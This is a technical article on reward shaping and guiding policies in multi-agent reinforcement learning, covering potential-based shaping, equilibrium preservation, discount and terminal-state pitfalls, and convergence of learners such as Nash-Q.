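# Reward shaping and guiding policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning: effects on convergence and final behaviour

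## Learning with several agents, and two ways of helping it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts what it does next. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time in one environment, and each agent's score may depend on what the others do. Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, mentions robot football and air traffic management as applications.

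Learning from scratch is slow, and each additional agent makes it slower because the number of combined situations and actions grows exponentially. Designers therefore often help by giving the agents extra rewards during training (reward shaping) or an existing policy to follow for a while (a guiding policy). Both methods can shorten training, but they can also change what the agents do afterwards, and with several agents this can happen in ways that don't occur when an agent learns alone.

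### A single learner

The usual model for a single agent is the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state s. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy gives, for each state, the action to take or a probability for each action. The agent tries to maximize its return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from following the policy from that state. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

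Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the discount factor with a corridor of three cells and an exit at each end. Only the lower exit gives a reward, which is 1. With γ = 0, the only move with any value is the one from the bottom cell into the exit. With γ = 1, going up and going down from the middle cell are both worth 1, since the agent can always turn round later, so it has no reason to prefer the shorter route. With γ = 0.9, going down from the middle cell is worth 0.9 and going up only 0.729, so the agent prefers the shortest route.

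An agent that does not know the rules of its environment has to estimate these numbers from experience. Q-learning is the best-known way of doing so. The agent keeps a table of Q-values and, as Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, corrects one entry after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between a fresh estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state) and the old one. The learning rate α determines how far the entry moves towards the fresh estimate. Suppose every entry in the corridor starts at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The first time the agent steps from the bottom cell into the rewarded exit, the entry for that move rises to 0.5. The entry for moving down from the middle cell stays at 0 until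 the agent next makes that move, when it becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The effect of the reward therefore spreads backwards about one cell per visit, which hardly matters in a corridor of three cells but makes learning very slow in an environment with millions of states and one reward at the far end.

The agent must also keep trying actions that its table does not rank highest, or it may never find the exit. Under a common rule, ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise.

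### Several learners and the idea of equilibrium

With more than one agent, the model becomes a stochastic game (also called a Markov game), which Shapley introduced in 1953. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, describe it as a combination of a Markov decision process, which has one player and many states, and a matrix game, which has many players and one state. All agents choose their actions at once. Their joint action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent i then receives a reward from its own reward function Rᵢ. The reward functions may be identical, which makes the game fully cooperative, or two players' rewards may be exact opposites, as in a zero-sum game. Rewards may also agree in some situations and conflict in others.

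The policies of all the agents taken together form a joint policy. If every agent but one holds its policy fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and a policy that solves it is a best response. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the rest. Write πᵢ* for agent i's policy in the equilibrium and π₋ᵢ* for everyone else's. The condition is then

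Vᵢ(s, πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ Vᵢ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*)

for every agent i, every state s and every alternative policy πᵢ. A game with a single state is enough to show how this works. Two agents each choose A or B, and each cell gives the reward of agent 1 followed by that of agent 2.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If agent 2 plays A, agent 1's best response is A, which earns 4 instead of 0. If agent 2 plays B, agent 1's best response is B, which earns 2 instead of 0. The same holds with the roles exchanged, so "both play A" and "both play B" are both equilibria. Both agents earn more in the first, but once they have settled on B, an agent that switches alone drops from 2 to 0, so an equilibrium can be stable without being the best outcome.

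When agent 2 plays A with probability p, agent 1 earns 4p on average from A and 2(1 − p) from B, so A is the better choice whenever p exceeds one third. At exactly one third, agent 1 is indifferent. This gives a third equilibrium, in which both agents play A a third of the time and earn an average of 4/3 each, but any small departure by one gives the other a reason to abandon the mixture. Which of the two stable outcomes a pair of learners reaches may therefore depend on what each plays early on.

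### Why each learner sees a changing environment

Suppose that agent 1 records only its own actions and rewards, and that agent 2 at first plays B nine times out of ten. Action A then earns agent 1 an average of 0.4, and B earns 1.8. Once agent 2 has learned to play A four times out of five, A earns 3.2 and B earns 0.4. The payoff table has not changed, but the value of A to agent 1 has risen eightfold, and agent 1 cannot tell why from what it records.

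Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the same effect in games with many states, where the probability that a given action leads from one state to another changes as the other agents learn. Amato explains that a Q-value in these conditions is an average over what the other agents did while the learner was collecting its data. The average goes out of date when those agents change, which they do partly in response to the learner. The guarantee that Q-learning eventually finds the best policy assumes a stationary environment, so it does not hold here.

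Independent learners each run a single-agent algorithm and treat the other agents as part of the environment. In 1998, Claus and Boutilier distinguished them from joint-action learners, which keep a value for every combination of all the agents' actions. Five agents with five actions each have 3,125 joint actions in every state, whereas an independent learner stores only five values per state. Devlin and Kudenko give this growth in joint actions as one reason why complex applications mostly use independent learners, which can do well in practice. Besides facing a shifting environment, independent learners have difficulty coordinating, as Amato points out. If two agents got the same reward for both choosing A as for both choosing B, each agent's own values for the two actions could be equal, and the agents could not use those values to settle on the same action.

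In the most common form of centralised training, centralised training for decentralised execution, the learning algorithm may use every agent's observations and actions during training, and even parts of the state that no agent can see. Afterwards each agent acts only on its own information. One early method, the value decomposition network, trains a separate Q-function for each agent so that their sum approximates the value of the joint action. Amato notes that a simple sum often performs poorly against later methods. The payoff table above illustrates a possible reason. The two matching cells add up to 6 and the two mismatching cells to 0. If each cell were the sum of one number from agent 1 and one from agent 2, both pairs of cells would have the same total, so no choice of individual values can fit the table exactly. More elaborate methods combine the individual values in less restrictive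 ways.

### Shaping rewards and guiding policies

The original reward r defines the task and is often sparse. Lu and colleagues give the example of a football player who receives credit or punishment only when somebody scores. A shaping reward F is an extra reward that the designer adds during training, so that the agent learns from r + F instead of r. In Q-learning, r + F replaces r inside the bracket of the update. In the corridor, a small extra reward for each move towards the rewarded exit would give the agent feedback on its first step, long before it reached the exit.

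The classic warning comes from a single-agent experiment. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. They reported that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The agent earned the reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal, and the other half brought no penalty.

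Klassen's slides use a simple example to show how a bonus can reward going in circles. A short track leads to a goal worth 100, and every move earns −1. Adding a bonus of 3 for each forward move makes a step forward worth 2, while a step back is still worth −1. An agent that steps forward and back therefore gains 1, where under the original reward it would have lost 2. Without discounting, enough of these detours will outweigh any reward at the end of the track. The learning algorithm is working correctly, since circling is the better policy for the reward that the designer supplied. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this type to bonuses that lack the potential-based form F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ gives each state a number.

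Designers can also help with a guiding policy, which is an existing policy, pre-trained or hand-written, that steers the agents while they learn, such as a hand-coded passing routine for a football team. The guide can choose some of the agents' actions early in training, so that they reach useful situations sooner, or serve as the starting point for their own policies. The designer can also penalise the agents for departing from it. The strength of this penalty is the guidance weight, ρ. At ρ = 0 the penalty has no effect, and as ρ grows the agents come closer to plain imitation. The typical danger is that a guide may hold the agents near behaviour they would otherwise have improved on, whereas a badly chosen bonus gives them something other than the task to pursue, as happened with the bicycle.

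### Three senses of changed final behaviour

With one agent, the optimal policy of the original task is the obvious standard for judging harm, and the bicycle bonus clearly failed to meet it. A stochastic game usually has no such single target. Devlin makes an exception for fully cooperative games; in other games, the agents' goals have to be traded off against each other. Even a cooperative game may have several equilibria, as the payoff table shows. Saying that some form of help "changed the final behaviour" can therefore mean at least three things.

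If agents behave differently after training with an extra reward, the reward may have changed the game's set of equilibria. In a small game, one can check this on paper before training by comparing the equilibria with and without the extra reward. Devlin and Kudenko tested a game in which the first agent chooses between a safe branch with a reward of 9 and a risky branch, where the pair receives 10 if both agents then pick the same action and loses 10 if they pick different ones. Picking different actions is not an equilibrium of this game, but the agents settled on it when Devlin and Kudenko added a bonus of 30 for reaching the mismatch state and smaller bonuses along the way.

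Shaping may also leave the set of equilibria intact but change which one the agents learn, which is called equilibrium selection. In the same game, agents without shaping converged to the best outcome 72% of the time. With one potential-based bonus they did so 100% of the time, and with another 0%, taking the safe 9 instead. Taking the safe branch is a bias relative to what the original reward alone would usually have produced, but not relative to the equilibria that reward supports, since the safe branch was already one of them.

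Finally, learning may have stopped at a point that is not an equilibrium. In the earlier payoff table, for example, if the guide plays A and B equally often and a heavy penalty keeps both agents at this mixture, each earns 1.5 on average, although either could earn 2 by always playing A.

Unclaimed gains like that 0.5 can also be used to tell the cases apart. For each agent in a finished joint policy, one computes how much it could gain under the original reward by switching to a best response while the others stay fixed. If no agent can gain, the agents are at an equilibrium of the original game, and only a comparison with unaided runs can show whether the help changed which equilibrium they reached. If any agent can gain, one repeats the calculation with the shaping reward included and any guidance penalty left out. If the gain disappears, the shaping reward has made the behaviour stable.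 Otherwise, the agents have stopped at a joint policy that is not an equilibrium with or without the shaping reward.

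## Potential-based shaping and why it leaves the equilibria unchanged

A potential-based shaping reward, F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), does not affect how much any agent could gain by changing only its own policy, so it neither creates nor removes Nash equilibria. The proof depends on conditions that a programmer can break without noticing.

### One agent

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding a shaping reward of this form to a Markov decision process leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. This holds for almost any function Φ the designer chooses, although a poor choice can slow learning.

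Klassen applies the idea to the short bicycle track, where a flat bonus of 3 for each forward move let the agent gain reward by riding in circles. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for successive positions replace the flat bonus. Without discounting, a step forward gives −1 + 3 = 2, but a step back now gives −1 − 3 = −4. Stepping forward and back gives −2 in total, the same as under the original reward.

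The general proof starts from the Bellman equation, which the optimal Q-values satisfy. The symbol E stands for the average over possible next states:

Q\*(s, a) = E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and take it away again:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ ( Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped process, with Q\* − Φ as its solution. Shaping therefore lowers every Q-value in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions does not change. The same identity holds for any policy, so shaping also does not change how far a policy falls short of the best one.

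The exact form of the bonus can matter a great deal. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained a single agent to cross small grid worlds with two different bonuses, both using a potential Φ based on straight-line distance to the goal. One bonus followed the potential-based formula. The other, max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)), rewarded progress but did not penalize retreat. The agent learned to reach the goal at least some of the time in 17 of 20 runs with the potential-based bonus, but in none of 20 with the one-sided bonus, where it went round in loops in almost every test episode. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that an agent moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells could collect a discounted total of about 2 from the one-sided bonus, while the task's own reward for reaching the goal is at most 1.

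### From one agent to many

Devlin and Kudenko reach the result for games by adding up the shaping rewards along a whole sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, and so on. With discounting, the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) remains from this telescoping sum, so the agent's return with shaping equals its original return minus Φ(s₀), whatever actions it takes.

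The three-cell corridor, with a reward of 1 at the lower exit and γ = 0.9, provides a check. The potential is 2 in the bottom cell, 1 in the middle cell, and 0 in the top cell and at the exits. An agent in the middle cell can go straight down and out, or go up first and then turn round.

| Route from the middle cell | Discounted shaping rewards | Their sum | Original return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
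| Straight down and out | 0.8, −1.8 | −1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Up first, then down and out | −1, 0.81, 0.648, −1.458 | −1 | 0.729 | −0.271 |

The individual bonuses differ greatly, but both sums are −1, the negative of the middle cell's potential. The direct route is better by 0.171 with or without shaping.

Now let several agents act, and hold every policy fixed except agent i's. The other agents influence which states occur, but the sum does not depend on which states occur. Each policy that agent i might adopt therefore loses the same Φ(s₀), and the equilibrium condition becomes

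Vᵢ(s₀, πᵢ\*, π₋ᵢ\*) − Φ(s₀) ≥ Vᵢ(s₀, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ\*) − Φ(s₀)

The two subtractions cancel, so agent i's best responses are unchanged. Since this holds for every agent, the equilibria are unchanged too. If transitions are random, the sum holds for each possible sequence, and therefore for their average. Shaping also preserves near-equilibria. If no agent could gain more than 0.1 by switching before shaping, none can afterwards. This is useful in practice because learners seldom reach an exact equilibrium.

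The designer can shape one agent, several or all of them. Devlin and Kudenko point out that shaping changes only the reward functions of the agents that receive it, not the states, actions or transition probabilities. When the other agents' policies are fixed, an unshaped agent therefore faces the same choices as before. Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach, because a potential works like a set of starting Q-values.

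The agents also don't need to see the states that the potential uses. Khabibullaev and Dandekar computed one of their potentials from a complete map, while the agent saw only a small square of cells around itself. The shaping terms cancel along every path, so they also cancel when policies respond to partial observations. A designer who trains agents centrally can therefore build Φ from information that the agents won't have when they act on their own.

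After T steps, the discounted shaping rewards sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Over an infinite sequence, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) must shrink to zero. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this requires a bounded Φ. With finitely many states, every Φ is bounded. Suppose instead that an agent starts on an endless line of cells, where the potential is 1 at the first cell and doubles with each cell outwards, and γ = 0.5. The term stays at 1 if the agent keeps walking outwards but shrinks to 0 if it stays put, so shaping adds an incentive to walk that is absent from the original task.

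### Separate potentials, and the claim of necessity

Lu and colleagues proved the result independently and allowed each player i its own potential Φᵢ. In a football game, an attacker's potential could rise as the ball approaches the opponents' goal, while a defender's could depend on the distance to the nearest opponent. Their proof treats each state as a payoff table whose entries are the players' Q-values at equilibrium. Subtracting Φᵢ(s) from all of player i's entries does not change that player's preferences, and the resulting entries are exactly the Q-values of the shaped game. With separate potentials, two opponents' rewards may no longer add up to zero at every step, but the equilibria remain the same.

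Their theorem also has a converse, which they call necessity. If a shaping reward is not potential-based, there may be a transition function and an original reward for which an equilibrium of the shaped game is not an equilibrium of the original game.

The proof builds such a game from three states. Player 1 can move from s₁ to s₃ directly or by way of s₂. The other players' actions have no effect, and nothing further happens in s₃. For example, with γ = 0.9 and a flat bonus of 3 for each move, the detour yields 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 in bonuses and the direct move yields 3. A potential-based bonus would have given both routes the same total, but here the gap is 2.7. The proof sets the original reward for the direct move at half the gap, 1.35, and all other original rewards at 0. Without the bonus, the direct move is better, with a return of 1.35 against 0. With the bonus, the detour is better,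 with 5.7 against 4.35, so player 1's equilibrium policy has changed.

Necessity is a worst-case claim, because the proof takes the bonus as given and then picks an original reward small enough for the bonus to change which move is best. Had the direct move had a reward of 10, it would have come out ahead by 13 to 5.7, and the same bonus would have done no harm. A designer who knows nothing about the game can rely only on the potential-based form, but a bonus of another form need not alter the equilibria of a particular game. Bahrpeyma attaches the same qualification to the single-agent theorem, where the form is necessary only if one assumes nothing about the transitions or the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless in any case. The three-state game is enough to prove the theorem, but only one agent's actions matter in it, so it does not show how often a non-potential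 bonus does damage when the agents affect one another.

A designer who knows the transition probabilities has more freedom in choosing shaping rewards. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives the example of a bonus whose expected value is the same for every action in every state, which adds the same total to every policy in a task without an end. Grześ also explains why potential-based shaping does not require this knowledge, by counting how often an agent enters and leaves each state, with later visits discounted. Entering a state adds γ times its potential to the reward, and leaving it subtracts the potential. Over the whole run, these amounts cancel for every state except the starting one, whatever the transition probabilities are.

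The same cancellation works in several wider settings. Mean-field games describe a very large population by its distribution over states. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2021) proves both directions of the theorem for these games, with potentials that may depend on both this distribution and an agent's own state. In multi-objective problems, the reward has one number for each objective, and a policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Mannion, Duggan and Howley report in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Reward Transformations in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* that potential-based shaping leaves the Pareto optimal policies unchanged, although it may affect which equilibrium the agents reach.

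### The same discount factor in shaping and learning

The cancellation fails if the γ in the shaping formula differs from the γ with which the agent discounts its rewards. The usual slip is to reward the plain difference in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which amounts to using a γ of 1. For a learner with a smaller γ, this bonus splits into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is the correct shaping reward and does not affect the equilibria. The remainder, (1 − γ)Φ(s′), is an extra reward that the agent receives at every step, including when it stays in the same state. At γ = 0.95, it equals 5 per cent of the potential of the agent's current state.

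Suppose an agent is in a state with potential 0 and the discount factor is 0.95. It can take an exit worth 8, which ends the episode, or enter a room with potential 10, where it can stay forever and earn nothing. Under the original reward, it should take the exit. Correct shaping gives it 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 for entering the room and −0.5 for each further step inside. The discounted sum of those penalties is −9.5, so entering and staying is worth 0 in total, and the exit is still better. If the shaping reward is instead the difference in potential without the discount factor, the agent gets 10 for entering and nothing afterwards, so it prefers the room to the exit. When other agents are present and their policies are fixed, omitting the discount factor can change an agent's best response in the same way, and therefore change an equilibrium.

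The effect of the term left over without the discount correction depends on the sign of the potential. Designers often set Φ to minus the distance from the goal, which makes the leftover term a small penalty for time spent far away. This penalty may suit the task, but it still changes the task. Rewards written by language models also tend to lack the discount correction. Partly for this reason, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes no invariance claim for the generated rewards it studies. It also warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes.

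In the best-known multi-agent case of the mismatch, *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) trained up to eight agents to carry items between machines in a simulated factory. They used γ = 1 in the shaping and γ = 0.95 in most of the learning, and judged the practical impact of the mismatch "negligible (at least in our case)". But they based this judgement on one scenario in which the learner's γ was also 1.

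That scenario is not a clean comparison, because it also had a different number of agents from the other scenarios and an emergency signal at which the agents had to freeze. More importantly, Ritz and colleagues had removed the original reward, so differences in potential were the only reward. In one of their schemes, the potential rises by 1 for each finished task and falls by 0.1 for each step. The plain difference is then an ordinary reward of 1 per task and −0.1 per step, and there is no separate original game whose equilibria it could change. In the comparison scenario, they matched the two discount factors and gave the final state zero potential. Every return is then −Φ(s₀), so in theory every joint policy should be equally good. Yet under one of the two reward schedules the agents still learned to finish their work, so something besides the formula must have guided them. The experiment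 is therefore weak evidence of what a mismatch does to a game that has a reward of its own.

Correct shaping can also look like a mistake. With a negative potential and a γ below 1, the formula contains a small positive amount at every step, even when the agent stands still. Long failed episodes can therefore score higher than short successful ones in the undiscounted totals that programmers often monitor. Khabibullaev and Dandekar saw this in three of ten runs that used shortest-path distance and a narrow field of view. The agents in those runs looped until time ran out and never learned the task. To test whether the per-step amount caused the failures, they added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, which made the shaping reward for standing still negative. Two of ten runs still failed, whereas none failed without shaping. The optimal policy had barely changed in any of these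 versions, so the cause must lie in the learning process, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar do not identify it.

### Where an episode ends

Devlin and Kudenko's sum runs for ever, but most training consists of episodes that stop. If an episode stops in state s_N after N steps, Grześ shows, the shaped return is

original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions help determine where and when the episode stops, so the middle term can change which outcome it prefers. Grześ gives an example with two goals. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent starts next to both, in a state with potential 0. The shaped reward is 1,000γ for the worthless goal and 100 + 10γ for the valuable one, so the agent prefers the worthless goal whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109.

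This is consistent with the original theorem. In the infinite version of the task, the agent would stay in the worthless goal forever and receive a penalty of (1 − 0.9) × 1,000 = 100 at each step. These penalties have a discounted total of 900, which exactly cancels the gain. A program that resets the environment at the goal never applies them.

With several agents, the leftover term can change the equilibria. Grześ returns to the coordination game in which a safe branch gives a reward of 9, matching actions on the risky branch give 10, and mismatched actions give −10. If the game stops after two moves, the mismatch state has potential M, and every other state has potential 0, then without discounting a mismatch gives M − 10. When M exceeds 20, this is more than either agent could get from any other outcome, so mismatching becomes an equilibrium. The old equilibria are no longer equilibria,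 because either agent gains by switching from a match to a mismatch, and the first agent gains by leaving the safe branch.

The remedy is to set Φ(s_N) = 0 wherever an episode stops. A state that ends one episode but not another keeps its usual potential in the episode that passes through it. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last shaping reward to zero instead, but this only moves the leftover term back one step, to γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁). Giving all final states the same non-zero potential works if γ = 1. With a smaller γ, the leftover term depends on the episode's length, so a positive potential rewards the agent for finishing early.

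When terminal states have zero potential and the other states have negative potential, any step into a terminal state, including a disastrous one, brings a positive shaping reward. In one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's tasks, stepping into lava ended the episode. With the straight-line potential, an agent halfway to the goal received a shaping reward of about 0.5 for stepping into the lava and about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The shaping rewards over a whole episode add up to the same total either way, so lava is never the better choice, but an agent that has just started training has not yet learned this. During the first 500,000 training steps with the wider view, 53 per cent of episodes ended in lava with this potential, compared with 23 per cent without shaping.

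When a time limit cuts off an episode, the correct final value of Φ depends on how the learning algorithm treats the cutoff. Some algorithms count nothing after it, so Φ should be zero there, as Grześ's rule requires. Others treat the episode as interrupted and bootstrap, which means they add γ times their own estimate of the last state's value. Shaping lowers this estimate by Φ(s_N), so the last shaping reward has to include γΦ(s_N) to compensate. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set Φ to zero at the goal and in lava but keep its normal value when time runs out, which is correct if the algorithm bootstraps.

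| | Learner counts nothing after the cut | Learner adds its estimate of the value to come |
|---|---|---|
| **Φ set to 0 at the cut** | Shaping cancels | Last step pays γΦ(s_N) too little |
| **Φ kept at the cut** | Last step pays γΦ(s_N) too much | Shaping cancels |

How much an error here matters depends on γ and the episode length. With γ = 0.99 and Khabibullaev and Dandekar's limit of 324 steps, the leftover, discounted from the start of an episode, is about 4 per cent of the final potential. With the same γ and a limit of 50 steps, it would be about 61 per cent. With γ = 1, it does not shrink at all.

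If the deadline is part of the task itself, like the final whistle in football, the last state is truly terminal and its potential should be zero. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) follows this rule in a simulated football game and uses the learner's own γ in the shaping formula. It also multiplies the shaping reward by a constant weight, which doesn't affect the guarantee because multiplying F by a constant is the same as multiplying Φ by that constant.

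### Games with a single state

In a game that the agents repeat for ever in one state, s and s′ are always the same, so the shaping reward is always γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ. With Φ = 10 and γ = 0.9, each agent loses 1 per round whatever anyone does. The coordination table with payoffs of 4, 2 and 0 becomes:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 3, 3 | −1, −1 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

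Playing A in reply to A is still better by 4, and playing B in reply to B is still better by 2. Agent 1 is still indifferent when agent 2 plays A a third of the time. The potential leaves the equilibria unchanged, but it also provides no guidance to the agents, since it cannot favour one action over another.

Other kinds of bonus can change the equilibria of such a game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of replacing each player's reward with the sum of both rewards, which makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium. No potential over a single state can do this, because it would change all of a player's payoffs by the same amount and defecting would remain the better choice.

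To make a potential informative, the designer can add the previous joint action to the state. Suppose that Φ is 10 if both agents played A in the last round and 0 otherwise, again with γ = 0.9. Two agents that switch to A receive a bonus of 9 in that round and then lose 1 in every later round in which they both keep playing A. The discounted total is 0, but because the bonus comes first, it may influence what the agents try early in training. Agents that observe the previous round can also react to each other's past moves. This may add equilibria that the one-state game lacked, but they result from the added memory and would exist without shaping.

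## Whether learning converges, and what shaping does to its speed

Potential-based shaping does not change a game's equilibria, and every finite discounted stochastic game has at least one. These facts do not establish whether a group of learners will reach an equilibrium, or how soon. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) apply the single-agent invariance theorem to potentials that come from a language model's scores. They confirm the theorem on a three-state task with potentials up to 20 times the size of the reward, but leave the speed of learning to later experiments.

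Convergence can also mean more than one thing. In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. Agent 1 wins 1 from agent 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time. Let x and y be the amounts by which the two agents' probabilities of heads exceed one half, so that agent 1 earns 4xy on average and agent 2 earns −4xy. Suppose each agent follows its policy gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to its policy raises its own expected reward fastest. With step size η, the updates are

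x ← x + 4ηy and y ← y − 4ηx

The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², is multiplied by 1 + 16η² at each step, a 4 per cent increase when η = 0.05. The agents circle the equilibrium and drift outwards until one of them reaches a probability of 0 or 1. Their average policies over many rounds can still lie close to one half. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, points out that many guarantees for stochastic games cover only such averages or mixtures of past policies. Anyone who deploys the final policies needs last-iterate convergence, in which the current policies approach an equilibrium.

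### Games with a convergence proof

Two-player zero-sum games are the best understood, partly because all equilibria of such a game have the same value. Littman's minimax-Q learner keeps a Q-value for every joint action and updates it with the payoff the agent can guarantee whatever its opponent does. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2003) reports the 1996 proof that these Q-values converge in every zero-sum game, provided the agents never stop exploring and their learning rates shrink in the usual way.

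Zhang's algorithm uses only each player's own actions and rewards and the states it observes, whereas Minimax-Q also requires the opponent's actions. Zhang measures progress by the total amount the two players could still gain by switching to best responses, taken at the starting state where that total is largest. This gap shrinks roughly as t^(−1/4) after t steps, so halving the guaranteed gap multiplies the number of steps by about 16. Under the same conditions, the factor for the 2023 algorithm of Cai and colleagues was more than 500.

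The proof assumes that the players can get from any state to any other in a finite average number of steps, whatever fixed policies they follow. Even the three-cell corridor violates this assumption, because an agent that walks back and forth between the top and middle cells never reaches the bottom one. The proof therefore does not cover many of the tasks for which designers want shaping, because in those tasks an agent can wander indefinitely without finding the reward.

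For games with arbitrary rewards, the classic proposal is Nash-Q, which Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, describe in its mature form. Each agent keeps Q-values over joint actions for every player. At the next state s′, it treats the current Q-values as the payoff table of a one-state game, called a stage game, computes an equilibrium of that table, and uses its own payoff there in place of the maximum in ordinary Q-learning:

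Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α [ rᵢ + γ Nashᵢ(s′) ]

The first convergence proof, from 1998, was incomplete. Bowling's *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2000) gave a counterexample to its central lemma and stronger assumptions that repair it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out the resulting condition. Either every stage game that arises during learning has a joint action that gives all agents their highest payoff, or every one has a saddle point, which is an equilibrium at which no agent gains by switching alone and no agent loses if the others switch. In both cases, the agents must always use that equilibrium in their updates.

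The coordination table with payoffs of 4, 2 and 0 meets the first requirement because both agents prefer the outcome with a payoff of 4. The prisoner's dilemma meets the second because, when both agents defect, neither would gain by cooperating alone, but each would gain if the other cooperated. The following table meets neither requirement.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
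| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Tables like this one can make Nash-Q unstable. Suppose that the agents update with whichever equilibrium has the larger total payoff. Both matching outcomes add up to 4, so an error of 0.01 in one Q-value can change which equilibrium is selected, and agent 1's payoff then drops from 3 to 1. That drop changes the Q-values of every state that leads here. If the agents choose different equilibria for their updates, the values may diverge. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves convergence for games of fixed length by assuming that errors in the selected values vanish as errors in the payoffs vanish. The values then converge at the last step first and at each earlier step in turn. Choosing by total payoff would violate that assumption in this table because the totals are tied.

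Shoham and colleagues object that the Nash-Q condition must hold for all the intermediate tables the learners pass through, which is very unlikely and hard to check beforehand. It may also be stricter than necessary. Hu and Wellman tried two small grid games, both of which violated it. Learning always converged in the game with one set of equilibrium Q-values and sometimes failed in the game with three. (*Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning*, from 2021, relies on the same condition for learners that take advice.)

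Convergence guarantees are stronger when agents' interests are aligned. In a Markov potential game, there is a single function Ψ of the joint policy such that, when one agent changes its policy and the others keep theirs, that agent's value changes by exactly as much as Ψ does. Fully cooperative games are Markov potential games, with the shared value as Ψ. Ψ is also called a potential, but it is unrelated to the shaping potential Φ, which is a function of states.

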